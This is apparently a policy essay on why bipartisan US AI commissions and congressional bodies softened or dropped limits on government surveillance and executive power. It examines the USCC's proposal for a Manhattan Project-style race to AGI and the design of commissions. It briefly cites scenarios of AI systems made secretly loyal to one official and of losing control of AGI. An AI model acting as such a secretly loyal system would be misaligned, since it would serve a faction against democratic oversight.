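| House report, 2024 | 2 for surveillance itself, 4 for notice and appeal | None by name, though human review would help | 2, as a problem for small companies | None |
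| 2026 proposals | 4, but only for a study of censorship | None | 2, since the new duties on firms are about safety | None by name, though whistleblower protection might help |

Concern about state surveillance advanced further than the other concerns, even though police and intelligence agencies would resist limits on it. But almost every score above 2 in the surveillance column represents a duty to study, report or notify. Several overlapping causes could explain this pattern.

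### What Congress asked for

Congress had mostly asked the NSCAI how to promote AI, so the commissioners could reasonably feel that a warrant rule for the police was someone else's responsibility. The Church Committee found abuses by the intelligence agencies after the Senate told it to look for them.

The mandate is a weaker explanation for the House task force. Its purpose, as Kudrin and colleagues quote it, was to detail "the regulatory standards and congressional actions needed", which is broad enough to cover police use of AI. The NSCAI's work on civil liberties also improved while its mandate stayed the same, so the mandate can't explain the improvement. The Michael Dukakis Institute complained that an earlier, 263-page set of the commission's draft recommendations often used "privacy", "fairness" and "transparency" but had no specific recommendations for putting them into practice.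 By January 2021 the commission had drafted the remedies in chapter 8.

Congress may also give commissions narrow mandates on competitiveness because both parties already care about it. Groups without a congressional mandate focus on it too. The Atlantic Council, the think tank behind *The GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, brought together "bipartisan congressional leaders" and industry executives and gave them the goal of maintaining American leadership in AI. A broader statute would help commission members who already want to examine the government, but it wouldn't make the others want to.

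### Who was in the room

In November 2023, Senator Todd Young, one of the hosts of the AI Insight Forums, said he had expected more disagreement about the role of government and was "frankly a little surprised" by how little there was. The guests may really have agreed, but the senators had chosen them, and Miller reports that only 13 of the 127 guests up to then had come from labour unions.

The forum on long-term risks shows more clearly how a guest list affects what legislators hear. Schumer asked each of the 17 guests for the probability that advanced AI would end in disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, noticed that those who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Russell was not neutral, since he had campaigned for a pause in AI development, and the pattern could also arise because people who think AI is safe are more likely to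 invest in it. Still, a senator who weighed all the answers equally would have given weight to some business interests.

Inviting witnesses had some effect on the texts. The House task force heard from civil rights groups worried about discrimination, and its members wrote recommendations on it. But the senators also invited critics of the security agencies and left out their main requests. Appointments probably matter more than invitations, because members can ignore a witness but may have to drop a sentence to get a colleague's signature.

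### When every member can say no

Political scientists have studied this kind of veto. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) how requiring more people to approve a decision makes it less likely to harm any of them but harder to reach. George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that existing policy becomes harder to change as more people can block a change and as their preferences move further apart.

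Suppose five members are discussing a rule on police use of face recognition. The possible rules range from 0, which is no limit and also the current law, to 10, which is a complete ban. The members' ideal rules are at 1, 3, 5, 8 and 10, and each member will accept any rule closer to their ideal than the current law is. The member at 1 accepts only rules below 2. The member at 5 accepts anything below 10, and the two strictest members accept anything above 0.

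The group could adopt a rule as strict as 9 by majority vote. If all five must sign, the rule has to stay below 2, even though the members want 5.4 on average. The result then depends on the most reluctant member, however strongly the others feel. If that member is happy with the current law, there will be no rule at all.

None of the AI bodies is known to have formally required every member to sign its report. But the NSCAI and the House task force both approved their recommendations unanimously, and a report that only one party supported would have defeated their purpose.

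Commission members who disagree can still sign the same report if its wording has more than one meaning. One member may read "appropriate human oversight" as a supervisor's glance at a list of matches, while another reads it as a detective's independent investigation. Unless Congress defines "appropriate", the agency using the software will usually decide what it means. Vague wording therefore tends to favour the executive, even when the members meant it as a neutral compromise.

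Commission members can also trade support for each other's priorities. The NSCAI recommended both much greater use of AI by the intelligence agencies and more oversight of that use, so members with different priorities each had a reason to sign. That may be why it has the highest score in the table.

In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006), David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen used a mathematical model to study committees that debate before they vote. They found that when a decision must be unanimous, members can be relied on to share everything they know only if everyone knows that they all want the same thing. If this applies to real commissions, the need for agreement may weaken the discussion as well as the final text.

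A competing explanation is that members may write vaguely because they don't know what a good rule would be. The NSCAI gave roughly this reason for proposing a further task force. The explanation is less convincing for the legislators, because some of them, such as Ted Lieu, had written firm rules in bills, which don't need everyone's agreement.

### Referral

Referring an issue to another body suits a divided group because the members who want the strictest rules and those most reluctant to regulate can both hope to win there later. That may be why the House task force left military and police uses of AI to other committees.

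Respect for committee jurisdiction is a good alternative explanation for legislators, who have to work with those committees afterwards. It doesn't fit the NSCAI, whose members were outsiders with no committee colleagues to offend but who also handed the question of legal limits to others. Jurisdiction probably determines where members send a difficult subject more often than whether they hand it off.

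### The president's party

Members of Congress care who is president, as the House votes on Section 702 showed when the White House changed hands. In a body with equal numbers from each party, half the members usually belong to the president's party, and on the House task force the other half belonged to the incoming president's party. So some members will nearly always have a reason to soften limits on the executive.

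Loyalty to a president does not seem to have shaped chapter 8 of the NSCAI's report much. The commissioners wrote their January 2021 draft mostly under Donald Trump and issued the final report under Joe Biden, yet the chapter changed little between the two, and the section on civil liberties assessments became tougher. This is weak evidence about sitting legislators, because the commissioners did not have to run for election.

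In June 2026, legislators saw the executive use its power over AI companies when export controls led Anthropic to withdraw public access to a model. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes that month's growth in federal oversight as "unprecedented". Yet the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, still mainly imposed duties on companies. Trahan, a Democrat, had no reason to protect President Trump, but she needed Obernolte's support, and he needed the support of other Republicans. The two may also have wanted a short bill that could pass, and the public record doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

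### China and the Manhattan Project proposal

Rivalry with China can make the abuse of AI look like something only foreign governments do. It can also lead a bipartisan body to recommend concentrating power at home. The clearest case is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. Unlike the NSCAI, it is permanent, and it belongs to the legislative branch.

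In November 2024, all 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) voted to approve a report with 32 recommendations (*2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations*, 2024). The first recommendation was for Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can at least match people at every kind of mental task.

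The commissioners proposed that Congress give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also proposed that the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to products that AI developers need. Suppliers have to fill DX-rated orders before any others, so a chipmaker might have to serve the national programme ahead of a university or a start-up.

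Both steps would concentrate capability. Public money would go to firms that already lead the industry, and the executive branch would choose among them. The commissioners did not specify in the recommendation who could give orders to the finished system, how officials could use it inside the United States, or how Congress would supervise it. Forethought describes a scenario in which the director of a roughly similar national project builds AI systems loyal only to himself.

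The danger of concentrated power depends partly on how the project is designed. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the government would work through contracts with companies, as it had in the Apollo programme. Several competing contractors would be safer than one merged project. But Kuiken added that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

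This recommendation was unanimous and is as specific as anything in the AI bodies' reports, so a need for agreement does not always produce vague text. In the face recognition example, unanimity blocks a strict rule because one member is nearly satisfied with the current law. But if every member thinks the current effort is much too small, even the most reluctant will accept a large change. The USCC's members apparently all wanted a bigger AI effort, and none insisted on a safeguard against its domestic misuse.

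USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) argues that some technologies give a lasting advantage to whoever gets them first, and that the country that leads in them will "tip the balance of power in its favor" and profit far into the century. Commissioner Kuiken also warned against relying on the intelligence agencies to notice that China had moved ahead. The progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Axios raised with him in February 2025, gives that warning some support. If AGI is coming anyway and the first government to have it gains a decisive advantage, it is better for that government to be a democracy.

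Axios asked how the commission had considered the danger that people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged risks but mainly answered, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." That does not address whether anyone would stay in control. It also assumes that the system would remain under democratic control once officials had it.

The commissioners recognised the danger of concentrated power in China. They wrote that power there was moving "into the hands of General Secretary Xi" and that, because dissent was suppressed and absolute loyalty required, it had become unlikely that anyone could talk him out of a catastrophic war. This is very close to the concern about AI replacing officials who could refuse orders. The commissioners saw why a leader needs people who can say no, but they did not ask whether AGI would leave an American president with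 fewer of them.

Congress had asked the commission about China, so its mandate, rather than rivalry, could explain why it did not say who would supervise its proposed American AI programme. But the members had already read that mandate broadly enough to design the programme, and a sentence on its supervision would not have taken them much further from trade with China.

Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing to build AGI. Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. In the commission's report of almost 800 pages, he found AGI mentioned only in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 set targets that looked to him like ordinary industrial growth. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians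 warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. In fact, the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles and the United States had dozens.

Lovely also listed technical mistakes, such as references to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed. The commissioners defined AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the best human minds at every task, so nobody could be sure when a programme to acquire it had succeeded.

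The essayist Gwern raised a different objection in a comment that Lovely republished. Suppose the United States gets AGI a year before China, and China responds with a crash programme. The American government would have to decide what to do with its lead. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, threaten force, share the technology or wait for China to catch up. The commissioners' case for racing doesn't depend on which of these a president would choose, but several of them would be enormous uses of power by a very small group.

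The commissioners can partly answer Lovely's criticism. They also received classified briefings from the intelligence agencies and can put sensitive findings in a classified annex, so they may have had evidence that he couldn't see. But their public chapter makes the race look less urgent. They found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that it and like-minded countries had the advantage in advanced chips.

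Commercial interests may also have influenced the proposal. Helberg advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, and OpenAI had called for more government funding of AI a week earlier, as ThePrint reported. Neither fact shows that a company was behind the proposal, and the other commissioners voted for it too. ThePrint describes the commission as known for hawkish proposals, so its members may have needed little persuading.

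USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) starts with a proposal for a single agency that would combine export control and sanctions offices from several departments. This could make sanctions harder to evade, but it would again concentrate executive power in response to China. AI, chips and data security were the main subjects of the commission's November 2026 report, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

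Rivalry with China can also support limits on power at home. NSCAI introduced its chapter on civil liberties by pointing to "techno-authoritarian governance gaining traction abroad" and used the contrast to argue for better safeguards on American agencies. The effect depends on whether members think the United States must pass laws to stay different from China or assume it will stay different anyway.

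### Did anyone ask?

These explanations all assume that members heard a concern and then weakened or dropped it. A simpler possibility is that hardly anyone raised it. Before 2025, few witnesses seem to have warned Congress that American officials or executives could use AI to seize power.

The best explanation for the empty column on capture by insiders is that the subject was barely raised, if at all. The Senate's forum on "doomsday scenarios" was the most natural place for it, and the guests included Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists who warn about AI. Miller's list of the issues discussed there includes nuclear weapons, biological weapons, deepfakes and competition with China, but not coups or secretly loyal AI systems. The list is a journalist's reconstruction of a private meeting, so somebody may have mentioned the idea briefly. Forethought did not publish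 its paper on AI-enabled coups until April 2025, after all three bodies had finished.

Lack of awareness does not explain why concerns about surveillance and control by a few firms weakened or vanished. The senators left out nearly everything that the ACLU, the Brennan Center and Ganesh Sitaraman had requested in writing, and the NSCAI left out the binding limits that EPIC wanted. Dated requests like these, compared with the final text, are the best evidence of whether members were unaware of an idea or knew about it and did not adopt it, but they do not show why members left it out.

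The concern about AI replacing officials falls in between. The senators weakened union leader Matthew Biggs's request to keep people in every national security decision. But in Miller's account, Biggs was speaking about labour issues, and no witness is known to have argued that officials should stay in place because they can refuse an unlawful order. The senators may therefore never have heard the argument about power.

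A lack of witnesses does not fully excuse the omission, because members can raise ideas themselves. Kuiken proposed the AGI programme, and his colleagues adopted it unanimously. Another commissioner could have proposed a safeguard for it. Without minutes, nobody outside the commission can tell whether a member did propose one and the others rejected it.

The 2026 proposals allow a fairer test because the argument about insiders had been public for more than a year when Obernolte and Trahan released their draft for comment. If the comment letters asked for protection against insiders who capture a company's AI systems, and the sponsors left it out of the FRONTIER Act, filtering would better explain that omission too. Filtering is unlikely if no letter raised the concern.

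## Whether bipartisan endorsement brings credibility and new law

An advocate of limits on government AI might accept a softened report if both parties' signatures were valuable enough. Those signatures could make the public more likely to believe the warning, help legislators in both parties feel able to support it, and lead Congress to turn it into law.

A commission's report can attract wide attention without changing policy, or lead to new law after being largely ignored. Jordan Tama, a political scientist who has studied more than 50 commissions, gives an example of each in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011). After the riots of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson's Kerner Commission blamed white society for creating the ghetto. Its report sold more than two million copies but produced no significant change in policy. The press barely noticed when the Hart-Rudman Commission warned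 in January 2001 of a direct attack on Americans at home. After September 11, Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill based on the commission's main proposal, and in 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security.

### Whether the public is persuaded

In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* (2014), Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook asked people about an American energy law and varied the description of who supported it. People tended to judge the law by party loyalty. This tendency weakened when they were told that some members of each party supported the law, but not when they were told that both parties as a whole backed it. Perhaps people can still follow their own party when both parties agree, but have to think about the law itself when each party is divided.

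An endorsement also counts for less when people suspect the motive behind it. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which people followed their party significantly less after reading that lobbying by interest groups and donors explained its position. A commission that included technology executives, like the NSCAI, could have the same problem.

Two recent experiments on AI are relevant, but neither tested the effect of bipartisan endorsement. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an online survey experiment run between December 17, 2025 and January 4, 2026. An AI model changed people's minds less after a warning that it favoured the party they opposed. This suggests that appearing partisan makes a source less persuasive, but the only source tested was a chatbot. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*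 (2026), people chose between pairs of invented AI regulations. The regulations varied in purpose, in whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and in whether they were national or international, but not in who endorsed them.

None of these experiments tested a commission, so the idea that a bipartisan panel could change many minds about AI is still a guess. A panel may not need to, since Pew Research Center (2025) found Republicans and Democrats about equally concerned about AI, though they differed on regulation. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, majorities across the political spectrum say the government has done too little.

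Voters in both parties also support at least one firm limit on military AI, though legislators are probably harder to persuade. In the summer of 2025, CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, gave 1,202 adults arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Of these, 74% wanted the United States to work towards one, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Support was higher in 2024, at 81%.

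### What legislators gain from a joint report

A politician who adopts a bipartisan commission's proposal can point to respected members of the other party who agreed with it. In 2006 the Iraq Study Group, with five members from each party, recommended a gradual withdrawal of American troops. President George W. Bush rejected its main proposals. But Tama recounts in a roundtable on his book that officials from Barack Obama's presidential campaign told him Obama had deliberately based his Iraq plan on the report (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*).

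A report that one president ignores can therefore help the next. A report that recommends limits on executive power is less likely to help in this way, because the new president would have to accept limits on himself, which Obama's Iraq plan didn't require.

The political value of a joint report also depends on whether the parties have already taken sides. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied state AI legislation from 2019 to 2022, much of which concerned government's own use of AI. They surveyed 129 state legislators and examined laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad early support in both parties, even for some regulation that might have seemed controversial. Advocates often kept that support by relying on academics whom both parties trusted and by avoiding areas where the parties were already fighting. Agreement became harder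 as lobbyists organised and legislators moved from loose principles to stronger rules.

Only about 2% of the invited legislators took the survey, so it is weaker evidence than the case studies. Still, the pattern resembles what happened in Congress, where both parties could agree that AI deserved attention long before they had to vote on giving a particular agency a duty.

### What predicts adoption

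In *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes* (2004), the political scientist Amy Zegart gives three reasons why presidents create commissions: to win public support for their plans, to give officials new information, and to build agreement among political opponents. A commission meant to win public support is unlikely to propose limits on the president, and it may not win over the other party. Bush appointed one to promote his plan to privatise Social Security, but no Democrats backed the plan, Tama writes in *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion* (Good Authority).

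In his book, Tama examined all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. To measure their success, he checked whether the government had adopted a commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 people, including commissioners, staff and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from one to five. The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

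Tama (2011), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, tested and found support for three predictions: that commissions have more effect if they follow a crisis, if the executive branch creates them, and if their mandate is narrow. *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that executive commissions formed after a crisis had about half of their recommendations adopted, on average, compared with about 31% for commissions formed without a crisis.

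Most of the AI commissions proposed in 2026 would start at a disadvantage by these standards, because Congress would create them and their mandates would be broad. Tama defines a crisis as a disaster or a government scandal, so alarm about what AI might soon do would probably not count as one.

Zegart was more pessimistic about commissions than Tama. She examined 12 panels that reviewed the intelligence agencies or counterterrorism between 1991 and September 11, 2001. Most reached similar conclusions about the need for reorganisation, yet little changed. Tama attributes the difference partly to the period she studied, which had no major crisis to force reform, and partly to her stricter standard. She asked whether agencies had carried out a recommendation, while he asked only whether the government had adopted it.

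Zegart's standard is better for judging limits on the executive. In the roundtable that Holsti and colleagues published, Glenn Hastedt pointed to the privacy board that the 9/11 Commission had recommended. Congress created the board, so the recommendation counted as adopted, but Hastedt called the board "virtually invisible" under both Bush and Obama.

The ratings have weaknesses too. Loch Johnson, another reviewer, noted that some rest on as few as two interviews. The Bremer Commission on terrorism outscored the Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence, although none of its main recommendations had been adopted after a year and a half. Johnson had worked for Aspin-Brown, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but the ranking is still odd.

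### How much unanimity helps

More than two-thirds of the commissions Tama studied issued unanimous reports. He argues that much of a commission's power comes from unanimity, because politicians take agreement among prominent people from both parties as a sign that a proposal is "both sound and politically palatable".

His best evidence is a comparison of two inquiries into the September 11 attacks. The House and Senate intelligence committees held a joint inquiry first, and some of its members wrote harsh dissents. The 9/11 Commission then covered much of the same ground, agreed on every recommendation and had far more effect. Slade Gorton, a Republican commissioner, said that he and others had chosen not to write minority opinions that would weaken the report.

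The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unanimity. The 9/11 commissioners also campaigned for their proposals long after the commission closed, which the joint inquiry did not do. Commission members also agree most easily on subjects where Congress finds agreement easy, so unanimous commissions might have more success in Congress even if their unanimity had no influence.

Tama also observes in *Crises, Commissions, and Reform* that commissions often inspire reforms that centralise policymaking, and that presidents can use commissions to assert power over agencies. This should worry anyone who wants limits on the executive.

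For example, Bush created the Robb-Silberman Commission in 2004, after inspectors failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Democrats objected that its mandate did not cover how the White House had handled the intelligence. Tama reports in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* that Bush then used the commission's unanimous report to reorganise the FBI's national security work over the objections of the bureau's director. The commission strengthened the president's control over the agencies without examining his own conduct.

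### How the Solarium Commission wrote law

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission shows how much a commission can achieve without a crisis. Congress created it in 2018 to design a strategy against cyberattacks. Its 14 members were four legislators, four executive branch officials and six people from outside government. Angus King, an independent senator, and Mike Gallagher, a Republican representative, co-chaired it.

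The commission published 82 recommendations in March 2020, and its staff turned 54 of them into more than 250 pages of draft legislation, so a legislator who liked an idea could introduce it without drafting the text. Commissioners also introduced proposals themselves. King sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Jim Langevin, a Democratic commissioner, chaired a subcommittee of its House counterpart. According to Defense One's *NDAA gets new wave of Solarium cyber amendments* (2020), King sponsored or cosponsored 18 further amendments to that year's defence bill, and Langevin helped submit at least 16.

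The commissioners were also lucky that cybersecurity did not yet divide the parties and that the pandemic disrupted ordinary lobbying just as congressional staff needed material for the bill.

Congress enacted the bill on January 1, 2021, over President Trump's veto. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021) counted 27 provisions that drew on 25 of its recommendations, though FDD's memo counts 22 provisions. Third Way's *The Militarization of Cyberspace* partly credits the commission for the sharp rise in cyber provisions in defence bills.

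One of the 27 provisions created a national cyber director in the White House. Others let the government's cybersecurity agency search federal networks for intruders without warning and issue subpoenas to identify vulnerable systems. Eleven order a study, review or report. As the commission describes them, none limits what the government may do to citizens. The Solarium Commission is therefore strong evidence that draft text and well-placed members help to enact new offices and powers, but it provides little evidence about whether they would help to enact a warrant requirement.

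An AI commission that used this method to seek rules for the FBI would also need members from the judiciary committees, which Baird left out of her proposed membership.

Even popular reforms can weaken after Congress enacts them. FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) judged that about 35% of the commission's recommendations were fully implemented, down from 48% a year earlier. Nearly a quarter of those once fully implemented had lost that status, partly because of staff and budget cuts. Two weeks before the report, FDD, which hosts the commission's successor project, had claimed that three-quarters were implemented, which can only be right if it counted many partly implemented recommendations.

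### What an advocate should want

Samantha Ravich, a Solarium commissioner, told FDD that when members could not agree, they considered whether a divisive issue justified printing minority views that outside critics could exploit. A concern can drop out of a report this way. Still, one staff member said the commissioners wanted recommendations specific enough for people to disagree with.

The right choice depends on how much stronger the divisive proposal is and how much dissent would hurt its chances. Suppose an advocate can have either a unanimous report that asks police to publish a list of their AI systems, or a divided one that asks Congress to require a warrant for face recognition searches. The numbers here are invented:

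| | Published list, unanimous report | Warrant rule, divided report |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the advocate if enacted | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of enactment | 40% | 10% |
| Value multiplied by chance | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The advocate should prefer the divided report in this case, even though it is much more likely to fail. If the chance of a warrant rule fell to 5%, the published list would be the better choice. That chance depends on events, and rises when a surveillance law is about to expire. A weaker rule can also raise the chance later by exposing abuses that strengthen the case for a warrant, or lower it by letting legislators say they have dealt with the problem.

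The calculation leaves out a possible drawback of consensus. If endorsement by both parties makes a proposal look reasonable, it may also make ideas left out of the proposal look fringe. A legislator who proposes a warrant rule the following year may hear that a distinguished commission studied the subject and did not recommend one. *Fixing the national security state*, a Cambridge thesis on commissions, notes that critics often accuse them of producing incomplete or politically convenient accounts.

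It is unclear how often omissions have this effect. Tama found that journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than a handful of a commission's recommendations, so many of them may never notice what is missing. But opponents of an omitted proposal have a strong reason to point out the omission. The House task force's list of unexplored subjects gives some protection, because nobody can fairly claim that its members considered those subjects and found them unimportant. A better list would also record which proposals the members discussed and why they stopped.

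An advocate could ask members to approve most recommendations unanimously and hold recorded votes on the few that divide them. That would preserve much of the benefit of agreement and show how many members supported a stronger rule.

### Designs that could protect a concern

A mandate that names the government's own use of AI would probably help most, because members could not easily treat the subject as outside their responsibility. The Church Committee's mandate named the agencies' abuses, while the Robb-Silberman Commission's left out the White House's conduct. Such a mandate need not be too broad. A commission that studied only how police and intelligence agencies use AI would have a narrower task than most of the 2026 proposals, which Tama's findings suggest would help it. Getting this mandate would be politically difficult, because Congress would have to agree to it before the commission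 could persuade anyone.

Commissions most need the power to compel evidence when officials have something to hide. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan appointed a commission to examine the secret sale of arms to Iran, led by John Tower, the Republican who had refused to sign the Church Committee's report. It had no subpoena power, and two central figures, John Poindexter and Oliver North, declined to talk to it. Holland notes in *Commission the Truth* that two separate investigations gave a harsher account of Reagan's part in the affair. An AI commission could adopt the 9/11 Commission's rule that a subpoena needed support from both parties. That would prevent either party from using subpoenas for a partisan attack, but it would also let the president's party block them to protect him.

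Separate views would let members support a strong rule without persuading every colleague. The privacy board's divided report on telephone records in 2014 shows that this can work. The fiscal commission that Obama created in 2010 was less encouraging. Only 11 of its 18 members approved its plan to reduce the national debt, and Congress did not adopt it, though 64 senators later urged Obama to support similar measures. Dissent can also overwhelm a commission. The Hoover Institution described the inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis as "essentially disintegrating" before it reported.

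When a commission drafts statutory text, its members have to decide who must do what, and by when. Drafting is therefore a good remedy for the vague wording that members adopt to avoid a disagreement. The Solarium Commission shows how useful drafting can be, but the failed cross-party bills on surveillance were also complete legal texts. Drafting saves legislators work, but it doesn't give them a reason to confront an agency.

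An outside counter-report is the only one of these designs that needs no permission from Congress. The shadow report on the Senate's roadmap came out too late to change the senators' finished text, but the Markle Foundation's task force on information sharing started early enough for the 9/11 commissioners to use its work.

Baird's six-month timetable for an AI commission would leave outsiders little time to respond to a draft, so civil liberties groups could publish short draft clauses on warrants, appeals and human control before the commission first meets, and ask its members to vote on each one. If they refused, outsiders would at least know that the members had seen the proposals.
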